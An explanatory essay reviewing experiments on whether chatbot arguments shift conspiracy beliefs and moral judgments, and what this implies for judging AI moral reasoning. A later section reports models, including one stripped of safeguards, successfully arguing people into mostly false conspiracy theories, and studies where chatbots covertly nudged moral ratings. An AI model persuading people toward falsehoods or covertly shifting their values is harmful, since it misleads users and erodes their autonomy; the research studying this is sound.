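# Do moral convictions resist AI argument more than factual beliefs do?

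## What is being compared, and why does it matter for judging a model's moral reasoning?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue against a person's beliefs in conversation. In recent years, researchers have tested whether this changes people's minds by asking them for a view, having a chatbot argue with them for a few minutes, and asking again. Some of these experiments concern factual beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, and others concern political or moral views. Whether moral views change less than factual ones is a question about human psychology, but it also bears on how to judge whether a machine reasons well about ethics.

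Suppose Anna is convinced that NASA faked the 1969 moon landing, and Ben is convinced that euthanasia, a doctor ending a patient's life at the patient's request, is always wrong. Each talks to a chatbot that argues the opposite. The chatbot can offer Anna evidence that bears directly on whether the landing happened, such as the rock samples that laboratories around the world have examined, or the reflectors on the lunar surface that observatories still bounce lasers off. It has no evidence quite like that to offer Ben. It can describe a patient for whom refusing euthanasia looks cruel, or ask why he accepts switching off a ventilator, but he may grant every point and still hold that doctors must not kill.

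### Facts, judgments, attitudes and convictions

Anna holds a *factual belief*, a view about the world that evidence could in principle show to be true or false. Ben's view is a *moral judgment*, a verdict that a particular act or policy is right, wrong, permissible or required. An *attitude* is broader and includes any favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a policy, group or practice, whether or not it involves morality.

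Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, uses two statements about immigration to distinguish beliefs from attitudes. The claim that immigrants commit more crimes than US citizens is a belief that crime figures can address. The view that there is too much immigration to the United States is an attitude, which may reflect concerns about fairness, scarcity, national identity or culture. Goel's experiment had ChatGPT correct factual claims. Goel also guessed that attitudes like the one about immigration levels might be much harder to shift, and many people would guess the same about Ben.

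An attitude is a *moral conviction* when its holder experiences it as a matter of right and wrong, not of taste or convention. The term comes from psychological research reviewed in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021). The main point of that research is that whether an attitude is a moral conviction depends on how the person sees the issue, not on the topic. The review criticizes a study of the 2004 US presidential election that counted abortion and gay marriage as moral issues, and the Iraq war and the economy as non-moral ones, without asking any voters. A voter may well have seen the war in moral terms and abortion as a practical matter. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* (Novak and Skitka, 2025) gives the example of three people who all want legal marijuana. One enjoys using it (a preference), another has noticed that many states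 now allow it (a convention), and the third thinks that a ban is wrong in itself (a moral conviction).

Researchers measure moral conviction by asking people about it directly. In a standard item, people rate how far their feelings about an issue are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions", on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Skitka and colleagues warn against using importance or certainty as a substitute, because a person can be very sure of a view and care about it a great deal without seeing it as a moral matter.

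A *protected value*, also called a sacred value, is one that its holder says must not be traded for money or other benefits. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that such values express absolute rules about actions rather than consequences. If so, people who hold them should be insensitive to quantity, judging one violation to be about as bad as many. Lim and Baron give the example of someone who says we should allow no animal species to die out under any circumstances. Ben's "always" suggests a protected value. Another opponent of euthanasia might have an equally strong moral conviction but allow exceptions when the suffering is bad enough.

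None of this corresponds neatly to the divide between facts and morals. Anna may have spent ten years on moon-landing forums, and her theory may be central to how she sees governments, experts and herself. Suppose an experimenter describes a runaway tram to a student, who judges that it would be wrong to divert it towards one person to save five. That is a moral judgment, but the student had no view on the matter an hour earlier and has no personal stake in it now. If a chatbot changed the student's view more than Anna's, we would have learned little about Ben. A fair comparison has to account for both what a view is about and how strongly the person holds it.

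A moral conviction can also rest partly on factual beliefs. Ben may oppose euthanasia partly because he believes that doctors pressure disabled patients in countries where it is legal. He may not feel any boundary between the two kinds of view, since, according to Novak and Skitka, people tend to experience their moral convictions as facts about the world, as plain as 2 + 2 = 4.

### How researchers measure a change of mind

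*Malleability* here means how far views move after a given argument, compared with how far views move in a control group that did not hear it. Measuring it requires two ratings from each person and at least two groups.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, follow a procedure from earlier work on conspiracy theories. Participants describe a conspiracy theory that they find credible and say what evidence persuades them. A language model condenses the answer into one statement, and participants rate their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). They also say how important the theory is to their understanding of the world. They then talk with a chatbot that argues against the theory, and rate the statement again. A randomly chosen control group instead talks with a chatbot about firefighters, the American medical system,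 or whether cats or dogs make better companions.

Studies of moral judgment can use much the same set-up. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants rate how immoral an event is on a scale from 1 to 9, and the chatbot is instructed to nudge the rating up if it starts below 5 and down if it starts above 5.

One can stretch a 1–9 scale to match a 0–100 scale. There are eight steps from 1 to 9, so each step is worth 12.5 *scale points* out of 100. The ratings then share a unit but still measure different things. Anna's 90 is a degree of confidence, whereas a 9 for an immoral act is a degree of wrongness. A person can be entirely certain that an act is only slightly wrong.

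The control group is there mainly because of *regression to the mean*, the tendency of people picked for extreme answers to answer less extremely the next time, even without persuasion. Suppose Anna's rating would average 85 over many days, but today she clicks 95. Her next rating will probably be lower, whatever she talks about in between. Costello and colleagues analyse only people who start at 50 or above, so their sample will include some whose first rating was higher than usual for them, and will leave out people who would usually rate the theory above 50 but dipped below it that day. The further a first score is from the average, the larger the expected drift back, as *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* explains for medical measurements such as blood pressure.

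The drift can look like persuasion even when people have seen nothing that could persuade them. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies*, had 13 students rate 280 photographs of faces for attractiveness. After each rating, they told the student that the average rating from 200 other students was on the screen but would not be visible to them. Half an hour later, the students rated the faces again. Yu and Chen then ran the analysis that earlier researchers had used to detect conformity, and it showed the students moving towards group ratings that no one had seen. This happened because the computer tended to assign lower group ratings to faces a student had rated high and higher ones to faces the student had rated low, and the second ratings would have moved in those directions anyway. The effect disappeared once Yu and Chen controlled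 for the first rating.

A chatbot that pushes low ratings up and high ratings down, as in the moral experiment above, moves ratings in the same direction as the drift. Without a control group or an equivalent correction, a reader could not tell the chatbot's effect from the drift.

A *two-direction design* deals with the problem differently, by randomly assigning people to a model that argues for a view or one that argues against it. Both groups drift alike, so the gap between them comes from the arguments. However, that gap combines movement in both directions, so it can be about twice the size of the difference between one persuaded group and a control group. Either design can also reveal *backfire*, in which people move away from an argument and hold their original view more strongly. Backfire may not show up in the average if other people move towards the argument.

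The following numbers are invented. In one experiment, people who believe the moon landing was faked rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and in another, opponents of euthanasia rate how wrong it is from 1 to 9.

| Invented example | Moon landing (0–100) | Euthanasia (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Heard the argument: average before and after | 80, then 66 | 7.5, then 6.3 |
| Control conversation: average before and after | 80, then 78 | 7.5, then 7.1 |
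| Difference between the two changes | 12 | 0.8 |
| The same in scale points | 12 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of first ratings, in scale points | 15 | 20 |
| Standardised effect (d) | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Belief fell by 14 points among the believers who heard the argument and by 2 points in the control group, so the argument accounts for 12 points. For euthanasia, the same subtraction is 1.2 minus 0.4, or 0.8 of a step, which is 10 scale points. So far the two views look about equally easy to change.

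The comparison looks different in the last row, which gives *standardised effects* (d). A standardised effect is a change or difference divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread around their average. For the factual belief, 12 divided by 15 is 0.80, and for the moral judgment, 10 divided by 20 is 0.50. By this measure the factual belief moved 1.6 times as far, mostly because its standard deviation is smaller. The hoax believers' first ratings are close together, as happens when an experiment admits only people from the upper half of the scale.

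The choice of standard deviation also matters within a single experiment. Costello and colleagues report two versions of d. The first divides the difference between two groups' changes by the standard deviation of the first ratings, as in the table. The second divides one group's own change by the average of the standard deviations before and after the conversation. If the standard deviation of the hoax believers' ratings rose from 15 to 25 because some gave up the theory and others kept it, the second version would give 14 divided by 20, or 0.70. The 14 would still include the drift.

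### The endorsement test

Ben's case matters to people who evaluate language models because the most common way to grade a model's moral judgment is to collect human verdicts on a set of cases and count how often the model's verdicts match. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) criticises this practice because a model can reach the majority's verdict for quite different reasons, and it does not treat majority opinion as moral ground truth. A simpler problem is that a model with better moral judgment than ours would sometimes disagree with us, and the benchmark would count those disagreements as mistakes. A benchmark of majority opinion from 1850, for example, would have marked a model wrong for saying that women should vote.

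The philosopher Seth Lazar, who runs a research group on the subject, writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. He is referring to reasoning about cases, not to conduct. His group judges whether a model's response is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range, rather than whether it matches an "objectively right" answer. That standard is sensible for most purposes, but a correct verdict outside today's acceptable range would fail it.

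A model's agreement with our present views, then, cannot show that its judgment is better than ours, but people coming to agree with it after hearing its argument might. The *endorsement test* judges a model's moral verdict by whether people accept it after hearing the model's argument. In its simplest form, an evaluator asks Ben for his verdict on a case, shows him the model's verdict and reasons, and asks him again. If Ben switches to the model's verdict, that counts in the model's favour.

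Irving and Askell (2019) discussed an earlier version of this idea in the AI safety paper *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which considers how to train systems on human values when people's quick answers are biased or ill-informed. They suggested that asking "Do you prefer A or B?" may be less accurate than asking which one a person prefers in light of a particular argument. Their suggestion reflects an ideal that philosophers call reflective equilibrium, which they describe as the answer people would give if their biases were pointed out and they had all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. A conversation with a chatbot is a very small step towards that ideal.

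The test also assumes that people can recognise reasoning they could not have produced. Bentham's Bulldog defends that assumption in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, arguing that it is easier to see that a great philosopher is doing good work than to do work of that standard. But the post draws a different lesson, that philosophers should grade a model on the quality of its reasoning rather than on whether they agree with its conclusion.

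Other researchers have tried methods close to the endorsement test. In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), experimenters collected moral judgments on 60 scenarios from people and from GPT-3.5-family models, then asked new participants whether they agreed with each judgment and, separately, with its justification. Their agreement doesn't show that they changed their minds, since they may have already held the view. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can defend its moral reasoning against critical questions, and notes that justification is sometimes owed to a party who can accept or reject it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes leaving out the human baseline and examining the structure of a model's judgments. It focuses on moral competence, the capacity to give acceptable answers for the right reasons, because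 a model might imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable basis for its judgments.

The endorsement test fails when people accept a wrong verdict (a *false endorsement*) or reject a right one (a *missed endorsement*). Irving and Askell worried that a judge with strong confirmation bias might make both errors, happily accepting misleading evidence and then refusing the argument that shows why it misleads.

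How easily people change their moral judgments affects both errors. If any fluent argument can readily sway them, a model can win endorsement for bad verdicts as easily as for good ones. If their convictions hardly move, a model with a better view of euthanasia than Ben's would fail the test with Ben, and the evaluator would record its correct verdict as a mistake.

An evaluator can find out which error occurred in Anna's case because there is independent evidence about the moon landing. If a chatbot talked her out of the hoax theory, she moved towards the truth, and if another chatbot talked her neighbour into it, the neighbour came to endorse a false claim. The evaluator has no such evidence in Ben's case. How much his acceptance or refusal is worth as evidence depends partly on how people like him respond to argument.

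## How far does AI dialogue move factual beliefs, even deeply held ones?

Much of the evidence on AI dialogue and factual beliefs comes from studies of conspiracy theories like Anna's. Psychologists have usually explained such beliefs by the needs they meet, such as a sense of control or of belonging to a group. If that is right, facts should do little to change Anna's mind, because she wants the theory to be true. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) suggests, more simply, that earlier corrections failed because believers in the same theory often rely on different evidence, and a standard rebuttal may not address what a particular person finds convincing. A language model can draw on enough information to respond to whatever Anna brings up.

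### How the conspiracy dialogue works

The procedure from the previous section comes from these 2024 experiments. Anna would state her theory and her reasons for it, perhaps that the flag seems to wave in the photographs although there is no wind on the moon. She would then rate a one-sentence summary before and after the conversation. The researchers required that her first rating be high enough, that her answer count as a conspiracy theory, and that the summary be accurate.

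If Anna was in the group that discussed their theories, the model would receive her rating, her written reasons, and an instruction to persuade her in simple language that the theory lacks support. In the 2024 experiments, the conversation had three rounds of messages and took 8.4 minutes on average. In later transcripts from Costello and colleagues about the moon landing, the AI argued that the Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge to hold it out, and that a hoax would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over fifty years.

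In the 2024 experiments, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory talked with GPT-4 Turbo. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group, and 27.4% of the discussion group ended below the midpoint of 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In a larger repetition, belief fell by 12.3 points more. This time the researchers dropped an opening questionnaire about 15 popular conspiracy theories, because it might have prompted some people to report a belief they would not otherwise have mentioned.

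Costello and colleagues contacted participants from the first experiment again ten days and two months after the conversation. On average, belief had not changed detectably since the conversation ended. The 14% of participants who did not complete the follow-up might have returned to their old view, but even if all of them had, the difference from the control group would still have been 12.7 points. A change that lasts two months is hard to attribute to politeness towards the researchers or a passing mood.

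The dialogue also weakened some beliefs that one might expect to be especially hard to change. Among people who believed that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election, belief fell by 10.6 points relative to the control group. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, was 5.5 to 15.7 points.

The more important people said their theory was to their understanding of the world, the less their belief moved. Among those who gave the highest possible importance rating, belief fell by 5.8 points relative to control, with an interval of 0.3 to 11.4. That is less than half the average effect, and the interval only narrowly excludes zero. If ten years on moon-landing forums have made the theory that important to Anna, the 5.8-point drop is the most relevant figure for her.

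### Taking out one ingredient at a time

The 2024 experiments could not show why the dialogue worked. Participants might have responded to the evidence, but they might also have deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, liked having a polite listener, or given in because the replies were so long. The belief measure might also have exaggerated the effect. Participants rated their belief just after spelling out their evidence, and the statement they rated often included that evidence. Someone could lower the rating because one piece of evidence had turned out to be wrong, while still believing the theory.

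In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested these explanations by changing one feature at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 believers talked with GPT-4 in one of eight versions of the dialogue. In the standard version, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
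| Model told to keep replies short | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| Rated statement leaves out the participant's evidence | 13.3 | 9.7 to 16.9 |
| First rating comes before the participant explains the evidence | 10.3 | 6.8 to 13.8 |
| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

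Only the last version clearly weakened the effect. The model still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, it used its first message to ask participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the 9/11 attacks. The model made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Only 5.7% of participants who started above the midpoint ended below it, compared with 16.5% in the standard version.

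Even the 3.8-point fall may overstate the effect of persuasion without facts, because this experiment had no control group. In the follow-up experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points in the control group.

The other versions produced similar results, but each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that the dialogue's effect depends mainly on an appearance of neutrality or on long replies, but either could still contribute a few points. The version without facts removed several things at once, including sources, precise details and logical argument, so we cannot tell how much each matters.

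The follow-up experiment had 903 participants and used a newer model, GPT-5.2. In the standard dialogue, belief fell 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9. Adjusted for first ratings, the difference from the control group was 13.1 points (interval 9.7 to 16.5), so regression to the mean explains little of the change. Of those who began above the midpoint, 23.1% ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

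A third group read a single message tailored to their theory, without any conversation. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, and the researchers estimate that the message had 79% of the full dialogue's effect. The simplest form of the endorsement test also gives people a verdict and reasons only once, and that seems to be enough to change some minds, at least about factual beliefs.

Most people, though, became less confident in their belief but did not come to reject it. The average rating of 65.9 is still on the "true" side of the scale, and about three quarters of those who began as believers were still at or above the midpoint after the standard dialogue. The average also combines people who moved a long way with people who did not move at all. In the earlier experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants why they had or had not found the AI persuasive. Of the 1,058 explanations they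 analysed, 474 came from people whose rating had stayed the same or gone up.

### Does it matter how important the belief is, or who shares it?

In *Just the Facts*, people rated the importance of their theory on a nine-point scale. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, the dialogue lowered belief by 9.8 points relative to control among those who called their theory very or extremely important, and by 14.7 points among everyone else. Each standard deviation of extra importance was associated with a 2.4-point smaller effect, but this difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 5.4 points smaller to 0.6 points larger).

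The non-significant interaction does not prove that the effects are equal, because the interval includes both no difference and a drop of five points per standard deviation, which would be a large part of a 13-point effect. A Bayes factor favoured no interaction by about four to one, but such ratios depend on how large a difference the researchers considered plausible beforehand. In the 2024 analysis, which combined two experiments with more participants, importance did significantly reduce the effect. Since the estimates are in the same direction, the best guess is that dialogue does weaken people's belief in theories central to their worldview, but less than their belief in other theories.

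The evidence on social ties is even less precise. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to say how many people close to them agreed with their theory. For each extra point on the slider, the effect was 0.065 points smaller, with an interval from 0.188 smaller to 0.060 larger. From one end of the slider to the other, the effect would be 6.5 points smaller, with an interval from 18.8 points smaller to 6 points larger. A reduction of 18.8 points would wipe out the whole effect. However, among the quarter of participants with the most support from people around them, belief still fell by 7.3 points relative to control.

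Trust in AI made a clearer difference. Costello and colleagues combined the GPT-5.2 experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people. The effect grew by 2.1 points (interval 1.1 to 3.2) for each step up a seven-point scale of trust. But even among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, the dialogue still lowered belief by 10.7 points (interval 8.3 to 13.1).

### Does it matter that the speaker is an AI?

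In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 participants talk with GPT-4o, telling some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. The label made no detectable difference to how much the dialogue reduced conspiracy beliefs. If people were mainly deferring to a machine, the effect should have been smaller among those who thought they were talking to a person. However, the expert label only implied a human, and not everyone drew that conclusion. In comments at the end, 45% of the expert group wrote as if they had talked to a human, while 21% suspected an AI. The result stayed the same when the researchers excluded those who had suspected an AI.

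In the same experiment, participants who did not name a conspiracy theory described another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 points for these other beliefs. Nobody had a neutral conversation, so both figures may include some change that would have happened without the AI's arguments, and the people in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, if one kind of factual belief can move twice as far as another, the result of any comparison with moral views will depend on which factual beliefs it includes.

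In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that it did matter whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. Participants discussed conspiracy theories about COVID-19 with a chatbot. Relative to a control group, their confidence in the theories fell by 7.9 points when they knew it was an AI, and by 13.8 points when they believed it was a human, such as a journalist or a communication student. The researchers had predicted the opposite, expecting people to be less defensive with a machine. But participants saw the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds.

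Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be warier of AI when their health is involved, or that attitudes to chatbots have grown more negative since the earlier experiment. Another possible reason is that the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human. Such doubts may be more common among people who were annoyed or unpersuaded by the conversation, so excluding them could make the human label look more effective than it was. The excluded participants' first ratings were similar to everyone else's, but those ratings don't show how they reacted to the conversation.

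Both experiments show that the effect does not depend on people believing that the speaker is a machine, but their results differ on whether knowing that it is a machine weakens the effect. Suspicions of political bias may also make AI less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the stronger of two treatments designed to raise such suspicions lowered people's ratings of the model's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations.

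### The people who did not change their minds

One small experiment seems to contradict the finding that AI dialogue can weaken even beliefs about election fraud. For the University of Maryland master's thesis *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, Conway (2025) recruited 25 people who had supported Donald Trump in 2020 and believed that fraud had affected the result. Fifteen of them discussed the election with a chatbot in three rounds, and their average confidence went from 81.7 to 81.9. The other ten discussed the best genre of music, and their confidence hardly changed either.

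Conway attributes the lack of movement on election fraud partly to moral conviction and partisan identity, but did not measure whether participants saw the issue in moral terms. Musical taste, which rarely involves moral conviction, was just as stable.

The thesis included only 15 people, so it cannot rule out a moderate effect. Individual changes ranged from a fall of 40 points to a rise of 20, and the standard 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 8. A true fall of six or seven points would fit both this result and the 2024 estimate for election fraud.

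The chatbot may also have left out counterevidence, which matters most. Its instructions called for counterevidence, but also for open-ended questions and no confrontation. One participant complained that it only asked questions and never gave any facts, and another said it didn't challenge any of their views with evidence. If those complaints are typical, the conversations were closer to the version without facts in *Just the Facts* than to the standard one.

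Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, examined transcripts of the 2024 experiments and found resistance mostly among the participants most invested in their theories. Some treated the chatbot as a gullible person who believed whatever official sources said. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one wrote. Others argued that liberals had programmed it, or lost patience and said they could not argue with a computer.

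In *Just the Facts*, too, some of the people whose belief had not fallen said that the AI seemed biased or untrustworthy. Someone who thinks the chatbot speaks for the government can dismiss anything it says without considering it. Others said that the AI had gone into too little depth or offered too little evidence, and better arguments might meet that objection. An evaluator who saw only the second rating could not tell the two groups apart.

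Wardle and colleagues also warn that the angriest participants may have come away believing their theories more strongly, an effect known as backfire. An angry message does not show that this happened. Researchers would have to compare angry participants' belief ratings with those of similar people who had a neutral conversation.

### When the model argues for the conspiracy theory

In all of these experiments, the model argued against beliefs that were mostly false, so people it persuaded generally moved towards the truth. They might have been responding to good evidence, or to anything that looked like evidence. To find out which, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested persuasion in both directions. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, and a version of GPT-4o without its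 usual safeguards argued either for or against it.

Belief averaged 55 at the start, then rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two shifts was not statistically significant. There was no control group, but drift could not easily explain why belief rose in one group and fell in the other. These participants began undecided, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether a model could talk a firm sceptic into a conspiracy theory.

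An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. Most people who moved towards their theory therefore moved away from the truth, and they do not seem to have noticed anything wrong with the arguments. They rated the arguments for their theory slightly stronger than the other group rated the arguments against theirs (4.1 compared with 3.8 on a five-point scale), and they reported learning more new information.

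The truth seemed to have some advantage. Arguments against the theories moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. The false beliefs were also easy to undo. When a second conversation corrected the model's false claims straight afterwards, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

The ordinary version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, was about as persuasive at raising belief as at lowering it. Among four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also raised belief when told to, by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly either refused to argue for the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to persuade.

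GPT-4o became much less persuasive in arguing for conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its case for a theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points (interval 2.5 to 6.6), while its case against one still lowered belief by 11.0 points. One reason is that the model made fewer false claims when it argued for a theory. The share rated clearly false in the fact-check fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for a theory, it also failed to do so, often because the facts it presented were evidence against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

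Even so, when the model did argue for the theory under this instruction, its effect was 64% as large as without the instruction. It could still pick out suspicious-looking facts, leave out the context that explained them, or place true statements side by side to suggest a false conclusion. Checking each claim separately would not expose this kind of argument.

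## How far does AI dialogue move moral judgments about particular cases?

Experiments on moral judgment, unlike those on conspiracy theories, usually leave few facts to argue about. Researchers describe a case, state what will happen if a person acts or does nothing, and ask what that person should do.

The best-known cases are versions of the *trolley problem*. In the *switch dilemma*, the case described earlier, someone can divert a runaway tram, or trolley, towards one person to save five. In the *footbridge dilemma*, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. A *utilitarian* judgment, based on the greatest overall well-being, favours sacrificing the one person in both cases. A *deontological* judgment, based on rules and duties such as the duty not to kill, tends to forbid it. Many people are willing to pull the switch but not to push the man.

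Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, gave participants advice about the trolley problem that ChatGPT had written beforehand, and the participants' judgments tended to follow it. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found in two studies, with 1,925 people in total, that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. The advice did not change some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. If that holds generally, an argument should change fewer minds about pushing a man in front of the trolley than about pulling a switch to divert it.

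### Reversing a verdict

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, compared the two dilemmas directly. In Japan, 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 rated the sacrifice in each dilemma from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). An experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a recording of ChatGPT writing a case for the opposite view. The text presented arguments from five perspectives and avoided emotional appeals. Participants read it aloud and rated the sacrifice again.

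About 32% of participants reversed their verdict in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma. The difference was not statistically significant, so there was no sign that the more emotional footbridge verdict was harder to change. Among older participants, 39% reversed their verdict on the switch and 41% on the footbridge, compared with 23% and 32% of students. This difference between the age groups fell just short of significance, and age may not be the reason for it, since only 12% of the older group had ever used a language model, compared with 84% of the students.

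We can't tell from these percentages how many people the argument persuaded. The scale has no neutral point, so someone who moved a single step, from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate", counted as a reversal. Some people would probably have taken that step if asked twice without hearing the argument, and Tamura and colleagues had no control group to measure how many.

They also acknowledge that they had no group that heard the same argument from a person, so the reversals may have had little to do with AI. The setting may have mattered too, because someone who has just read a counterargument aloud in front of an experimenter may feel obliged to concede something. Afterwards, the researchers told participants that the AI had not found their first judgment to be wrong, presumably because some might have thought it had.

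### Advice on everyday dilemmas

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) includes a dilemma closer to everyday life than the trolley problem. Someone agrees to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds that they could get $300 online. Participants used a 100-point slider to say what the person should do, from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

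In the first experiment, 189 people in the UK read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. Some received only altruistic advice and others only selfish advice. The two groups' judgments ended up about 13 points apart, so each kind of advice moved judgments by only six or seven points if the two kinds were equally strong. Half of the participants believed the advice came from a philosopher with a PhD, but this made no significant difference to how far it moved them.

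In the second experiment, 490 people judged a dilemma before and after the advice. They moved the slider by 18.5 points on average, but this figure includes movement away from the advice, so the net change is more informative. Among people who had previously received sensible answers from the same chatbot, altruistic advice moved judgments about 6 points towards the altruistic option, and selfish advice moved them about 18 points towards the selfish option.

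Selfish advice may have had more effect because most people started on the altruistic side. In the third experiment, initial ratings averaged about 25 on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic), which left much more room to move down than up. People who already think the uncle should get his laptop also learn little from a chatbot that agrees with them.

For another group in the second experiment, the researchers had the chatbot give bad answers to questions asked before the dilemma. It advised one participant whose teammates were not doing their share of a project to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Participants rated this version as much less trustworthy, but its later advice on the dilemma moved their judgments about as far as the other version's advice did.

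These results probably overstate how far advice would move people on everyday dilemmas in general. In the first experiment, among participants who knew the advice came from an AI, its direction made a significant difference in only three of the six dilemmas. Landes and colleagues used two of those three in the second experiment, which was a sensible way to study why advice works but left out the dilemmas where it had not clearly worked.

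A third experiment, with 663 people, used only selfish advice. Judgments moved about 8 points towards the advice when the chatbot gave either good reasons or none, with no detectable difference between the two. That was less than half the shift in the previous experiment. Absurd reasons moved judgments about 7 points away from the advice.

### Making an act seem more or less wrong

People can also change how wrong they think something is without changing their verdict. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* measured this with the 1–9 immorality ratings described earlier. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated eight events, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They discussed four of the events with a chatbot for five minutes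 each. After rating the other four, they talked with a chatbot about something unrelated. They then rated each event again, and 47 of them rated the events a third time about two weeks later.

The chatbot tried to raise low ratings and lower high ones without telling participants. It had no instruction to stop at the midpoint, but average ratings stayed on the side where they had started.

| Average immorality rating (1–9) | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
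|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued that the event was worse (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued that the event was less bad (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated conversation (the same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row has fewer people because many participants gave no rating below 5 to any event they discussed with the persuasive chatbot. On the common 0 to 100 scale, the low ratings rose by about 16 points just after the conversation, and the high ratings fell by about 6. People still regarded the events as clearly immoral after the high ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98.

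Regression to the mean would have moved ratings in the same directions as the chatbot's arguments. The steady averages in the control row do not rule it out, because that row combines events people first rated high with events they first rated low, and a fall in one group could cancel a rise in the other.

The researchers' overall measure of persuasion has the same weakness. If someone's rating drifts from 8 to 7 for no particular reason, the drift counts as a 12.5% change in the chatbot's favour after a persuasive conversation, but as a 12.5% change in the other direction after an unrelated one. Drift alone could therefore create a difference between the two conditions.

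In the supplement, the researchers check for regression to the mean by splitting the control events into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly during the session, and ratings changed significantly more after the persuasive conversations, in both directions. The immediate effect is therefore unlikely to be regression alone. People who rate the same event twice within a few minutes probably remember their first answer, so their ratings have little chance to drift.

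The same check makes the two-week result less secure. Between the second and third ratings, the high control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the fall in the control ratings also removed part of the difference between the two groups. The supplement does not compare the total change from first to last rating in the persuaded group with the change in control events that had similar first ratings, which would show how much of the difference remained.

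The paper also says the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the averages in the table do not support this. Just after the conversation, ratings had fallen by 0.50 when the chatbot argued for leniency and by 0.03 in the control condition. Two weeks later, they had fallen by 0.67 and 0.20. The difference between the conditions is 0.47 both times, before any correction for the mixture of high and low ratings in the control condition.

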